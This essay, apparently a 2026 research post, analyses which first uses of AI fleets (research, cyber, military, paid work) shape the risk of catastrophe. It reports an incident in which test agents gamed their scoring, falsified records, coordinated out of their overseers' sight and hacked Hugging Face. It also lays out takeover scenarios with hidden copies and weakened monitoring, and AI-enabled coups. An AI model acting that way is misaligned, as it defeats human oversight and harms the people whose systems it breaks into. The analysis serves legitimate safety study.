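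The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before the most dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Taken at face value, the delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. But if it really postpones progress by three days, as Lifland estimates, Anthropic loses only about three days of its lead. The delay may be a greater sacrifice than Lifland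 estimates or a smaller one than Amodei suggests, but it can't do little for safety and also set Anthropic back substantially in the race.

Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had raised $81 billion in its share offering less than two weeks earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay did not affect the models already on sale.

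Amodei expects such limits to spread by example. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but the people who would have to carry out more demanding ones are doubtful. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

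### Will rivalry bring a state-led project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He expected AI far more capable than that to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thought a lead of only months might be enough. He thought China could compete by building data centres faster and stealing American methods, and that American AI companies' security was too poor to prevent the theft. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

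By December 2026, part of this had come true. Leading models ran on classified networks, officials worried about Chinese spies in AI companies, and the Pentagon had shown it would punish a developer for refusing its terms. But private companies still owned the models, chose the research and raised the money.

The government's biggest intervention that autumn was a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Trump and six companies agreed it on 29 September, and it provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super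 Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it did, rules about audits and boards would leave the companies in charge of their fleets.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right, but events so far suggest that he underestimated how much a government can get without running the project itself. The Pentagon obtained several leading models for at most $800 million, and private investors paid for the data centres. The case for a government takeover would strengthen if one company pulled far ahead, or if a theft convinced officials that private security had failed.

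The military argument for a takeover is also disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could fully test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly believed that China was about to gain a decisive advantage might still nationalise an AI company.

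### The case for wide adoption

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, think a secret state project would be a mistake. They argue that AI resembles electricity more than a bomb because its value comes from thousands of separate uses, so the country that applies it best across its economy would gain more than the country that invents it. Secrecy would slow adoption and make the public suspicious. They also warn that a contest in giant building projects would suit China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

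Some argue that a government should want its AI fleet to do ordinary paid work early, even in businesses with no connection to defence. They draw on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standard parts through many industries. Japan later led in some electronics but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

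One Pentagon official's experience supports Ding. The official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official could not build agents on the department's platform or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's account, but it describes a twelvefold slowdown from poor adoption, much larger than any difference between the leading models.

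Chessen and Martell's preferred model, the Apollo programme, fits their argument less well. Apollo was a government project with one narrow goal, and its benefits to other industries were mostly by-products. Their practical proposals, such as local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, draw more on the American agricultural advisers they mention than on Apollo.

A larger difficulty is that the changes Ding describes took decades, so a country that invented something first had little time advantage over one that copied it well. If AI research speeds itself up, or robot production doubles every year, a two-year lead could be enough to gain a lasting advantage. Wide adoption is the better guide if progress stays gradual, but a state that expects AI to speed up its own software development has more reason to favour research.

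### China's approach

China's published policy is closer to Ding's advice than to the Manhattan Project. In August 2025 its government issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The plan aims for over 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build many of the best Chinese models and give several of them away, which helps adoption at home and abroad.

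The Chinese state also has more power to redirect those companies if it changes its mind. It controls the largest banks and the electricity grid, and a company would have little hope of beating it in court the way Truman's opponents beat him. Its main handicap is the shortage of chips. Chessen and Martell expect it to partly make up for this by using larger numbers of older chips and plentiful power. A secret military programme could exist alongside the public plan, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

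In autumn 2026, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Proposals for shared control

Gertz and Kilcrease want the US government to change companies' incentives rather than write detailed rules, which would soon be out of date. They would attach security conditions to permits for AI infrastructure and use export policy to keep advanced chips from China while encouraging friendly countries to buy American products. They would also clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, support insurance against such harm, and have government buyers demand safe systems. To prevent any developer from becoming too big to control, they propose antitrust guidance on how concentrated the industry may become.

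In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to demand fewer restrictions, which shows a problem with relying on government buyers. A more useful proposal is to require companies to tell the government about serious risks from internal use, which no customer examines.

Amodei would go further. He wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and government power to block dangerous training runs as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even when they obeyed the rules. Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls.

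In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for instance by running them on separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government customers. The separation would help rivals see how much of a fleet of chips was doing military work, which they can't do when the same chips can both plan strikes and process invoices.

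The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, along with an international agreement to slow down. A cap would be the most direct way for a government to set the order of uses. Cutting research from half of OpenAI's computing power to a quarter at the end of 2025 would have freed about 435,000 H100-equivalents for customers, science or defence. But AI agents that do research run on the same kind of chips as agents that serve customers, so inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on.

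## How does the first use affect the risk of catastrophe?

The worst outcomes are that AI systems permanently take control from people, that a small group uses the systems to seize power, or that fear of falling behind leads to a war or a reckless race. Each use affects these risks through what it gives the systems or their owner. For example, if a model has a flaw that makes it cheat, copies answering customers' emails would spoil some of the emails, but copies helping to design the next model could spread the flaw to every later system.

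| First use | What it gives the systems or their owner | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Influence over how later AI systems behave | People still choose most ideas and approve training runs |
| Cyber operations | Access to other people's networks | Network owners can repair flaws and shut intruders out |
| Military work | Weapons, and officers who rely on AI advice | Most weapons still need crews, fuel and repairs |
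| Factories, mines and energy | The means to keep running without people | Building them takes years and is hard to hide |
| Paid work | Money, and contact with millions of people | Customers notice faults and complain |

AI research and cyber operations need only computers, so their dangers could appear years before those of automated factories. Paid work is safer in one important way, because it exposes faults to people who have no reason to hide them.

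### Could a fleet overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people?

Many writers on AI takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have imagined a system far more intelligent than any person. In the Cold Takes essay where he estimates fleet size, Karnofsky argues that systems with roughly human abilities could take over too. He assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and work together, and asks only whether they would succeed.

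In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of AI copies, each as capable as a well-paid engineer or trader, could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run still more copies. People could switch off the servers, so the copies would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe from shutdown. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or hide on their own company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From a safe base they could develop weapons, break into computers around the world and build robots until they were strong enough to defeat humanity.

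| Step in the argument | First uses that would help most |
|---|---|
| Run a very large number of copies | AI research, paid work |
| Cooperate without people noticing | AI research inside the company |
| Find a base safe from shutdown | Cyber operations, or paid work that brings money and human allies |
| Obtain weapons | Military work, factories |
| Keep running without human workers | Factories, energy |

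A first fleet of 5 million copies would equal only about 0.1 per cent of the world's working-age population, whereas Karnofsky imagined 5 to 10 per cent. This small size offers only brief protection, because the fleet could grow quickly. If the owner's computing power grew fourfold in a year and the cost of a given level of performance fell thirteenfold, the fleet would grow to 260 million. The true increase would be smaller, because better chips contribute to both trends.

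AI's dependence on people is a better reason to doubt an early takeover. Data centres need technicians, spare parts and electricity, and AI copies that attacked humanity before they had robots would soon lose all three. Karnofsky replies that human allies could do the physical work. A few allies could probably keep a small data centre going, but they could hardly run the power stations and chip factories that a whole fleet needs. Automated industry comes late, but it matters a great deal to the argument because it would remove this obstacle.

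Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one fleet could defeat the rest. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the systems side with one another against people. But models from competing developers would then have to share a goal, or at least make a deal, and there is little evidence that they would. Some also hope that people would see a takeover coming. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still break out suddenly.

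### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by giving tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks on what it thought were isolated computers. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with each other, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and a few agents coordinated the rest. Some gave up their own chance of passing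 the test to get information for the others.

The agents' main motive was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 were mainly looking for information about the scoring, and about 30 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scoring program never checked how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

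This is far from wanting to overthrow humanity, but two thirds of those 100 agents also showed an interest in gaining access or passwords that the group could use for other things, which is closer to the behaviour Karnofsky describes. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered telling a person.

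In at least 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified entries as small experiments meant to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but people would have read the same records.

The incident illustrates the risks of using systems inside a company. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect customers. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version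 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

People missed warnings too. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent use a message board about a month before a security alert on 27 June. The staff on duty traced the alert to the agents but decided not to stop the test. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. This makes Karnofsky's idea that AI copies could operate secretly on their company's servers much less far-fetched than it was in 2022.

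Selling a model to the public would not necessarily have revealed the problem. The other 5 per cent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. Ordinary customers rarely give thousands of agents impossible hacking tasks, so they may never see this behaviour. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates, the agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and METR could not run the main model itself. The records were so long that the investigators had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying about what it read, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

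Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than METR. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the July events seem more than 50 per cent of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then recruit later, more capable models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed over more of its research to AI. By the time the group controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

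The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people or to survive the end of the test. But Cotra's account shows why AI research may be the most dangerous first use. The group would need no robots or weapons until the last step, because people would keep supplying chips and training new models.

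### Could a small group use a fleet to seize power?

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, but AI systems might do the same work without refusing. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that if machines did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no effect, and that AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died.

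Military work is the most obvious route to seizing power, since it gives the AI's owner armed force. AI research could offer a less visible route. A few people inside a company might train a model to serve them secretly, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the later versions that armies and ministries buy. According to the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, models with strong cyber skills also reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state at a critical moment. Disrupting a state is much easier than governing it, though, since shutting down a ministry's computers doesn't give a group command of the army.

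The best reason to expect attempts at an AI-enabled coup to fail is that many people would have the motive and the means to stop them. Competitors have usually matched a leading model within months, and politicians, courts and voters all stand to lose power. A plotter would also have to worry that the AI might turn on them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who attempts one has to trust the systems with force and can't easily have people supervise them, which would make it much easier for the systems to take power themselves. Distrust of AI may therefore deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could cause both a coup and an AI takeover.

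Some concentration of power could reduce other risks. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other dangers of AI overall. The struggle to become the only developer could itself be very dangerous.

Giving governments more control over AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier. 80,000 Hours suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the best systems, checking models for secret loyalties and training them to obey the law. These measures would be most useful before armed forces come to depend on a fleet of AI systems. A coup by the owner of the first fleet seems unlikely as long as several companies have similar models and most weapons need human crews. It would become more likely if AI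 research put one owner far ahead and a government then gave that owner's systems control of its weapons.

### Would a rival rush or attack?

A state can also create danger by trying to avoid defeat. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes a game in which two countries each choose between a careful approach and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops human-level AI, and the other later benefits from using it.

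In an invented example of such a game, the winner gains 10 points. If both countries rush or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. A country that rushes alone wins 90 per cent of the time. AI developed in a rush harms both countries equally.

| Harm to each country from rushed AI | Gain for the runner-up | Each country's result if both are careful | Each country's result if both rush | Result for a country that rushes alone | Result for its careful rival |
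|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

In the top row, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 5 points instead of 7. In the other rows, a country does best by being careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, but it will still rush if it expects its rival to rush. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when the expected harm outweighs the advantage of being first, but that it isn't guaranteed.

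How the winner first uses its fleet affects its lead over the runner-up. AI research and weapons widen the lead, because the winner can build on its gains or use them against the runner-up. Selling medicines and AI services abroad narrows it. The game probably exaggerates the incentive to rush, since it allows only one winner and treats human-level AI as a sudden jump, whereas in 2026 several companies were within months of one another.

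*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar analysis to dangers that accumulate and affect everyone, such as misuse. These dangers could give rivals a reason to cooperate. But beliefs about the stakes matter as much as the true stakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting lead is itself a serious danger to the United States. It recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on ideas that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

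A state that expects to lose the AI race might go to war, which would be worse than rushing its own development. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might do this to secure the advantages of human-level AI or to deny them to a rival. If the rival's AI systems are improving themselves, the gap grows every month, and a state that would be helpless in two years may prefer to fight now. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to move, which makes them easier to attack.

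But the attacker would certainly be starting a war, to prevent a defeat that might never come. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify this, and sees no obvious point at which to strike. Even the threat of such attacks could be destabilising, because each side would be watching the other for a danger that neither could recognise with confidence. A country might also not feel threatened by its rival's progress in the first place. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI development closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

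Secret AI research would probably alarm a rival more than an AI fleet that visibly serves customers. But the same chips can do either, so a rival may fear a commercial fleet as well. Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power between the two would reduce that fear if rivals believed them.

### Forethought's three paths

The dangers of advanced AI also depend on what the world is like when it arrives. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* argues that early changes affect who holds power, what people understand about AI and what tools they have to deal with the next one. It illustrates this with three possible paths.

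On one path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid surge in AI research that the public largely doesn't notice. Governments, with the same laws and institutions as before, then face extremely capable systems that perhaps no one can control. Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous.

If AI speeds up much of the economy first, people learn by trial and error how to manage AI workers, and society becomes richer and may take the risks more seriously. But unemployment could rise, a few people could become enormously rich, and governments could struggle to keep up. New technologies might also lead to wars.

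On the remaining path, people first use AI to build better tools for judgement. These tools help them find reliable information, forecast events and reach agreements, so they can avoid obvious mistakes and coordinate on a larger scale. The same tools could mislead millions if their makers built them badly or used them to manipulate people.

The events of 2026 don't fit neatly into any of these paths. When Forethought wrote, about a billion people were already using chatbots every week, so AI was widely known. But American unemployment had barely changed by November, while AI had begun to speed up research at Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence. So the public can know that a surge is happening without being able to judge how fast or dangerous it is.

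Forethought thinks people could change the order by investing more in some technologies or helping users adopt them sooner. Anthropic changes it slightly by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. A government could also pay for uses that companies neglect.

Speeding up the economy first might not delay the dangerous research, though. Anthropic uses its income from ordinary customers to rent chips, many of which it uses for research, so more paid work could bring the surge forward. Investing in judgement tools looks safer in this respect, because they earn little money that could pay for a race. Funders would still need independent tests of whether the tools made people's beliefs more accurate.

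### Would early protective uses lower the risk?

Protective work would use a small part of an AI fleet. Running 1 per cent of 5 million copies would take about 33,000 H100-class chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $870 million a year, or 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Safety research would need more chips for its experiments, but a government could easily pay for them if companies would not.

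Companies have some reason to pay for safety and security work themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, was still on hold. RAND (2026) similarly argues that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. But a competitor that skips this work may still get ahead before anything goes wrong, so self-interest alone will probably produce too little of it.

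Repairing software is the easiest protective use to justify. It makes break-ins harder for criminals, hostile states and AI systems, and formal verification can prove that some kinds of flaw are gone. It also makes a country less vulnerable to a rival's fleet of AIs, which weakens the case for rushing or attacking. The main danger is that someone could steal the list of unrepaired flaws and exploit them, so the owner should search for no more flaws than the software's maintainers can promptly fix.

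Safety research is more important but harder to delegate. If the copies are untrustworthy, asking them to make the next model safe gives them as much influence over that model as any other AI research would. Even honest copies can do poor work. The agents that helped METR wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In one case, an agent did not clearly say that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

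METR could not have finished in six days without those agents, so refusing such help would also have drawbacks. It makes sense to start with work that people can check without trusting the copies that did it. For example, OpenAI tested its monitoring software on recordings of the July attack, where investigators already knew what the agents had done. Copies could build thousands of similar tests and improve the monitors, while people held back some recordings for the final check.
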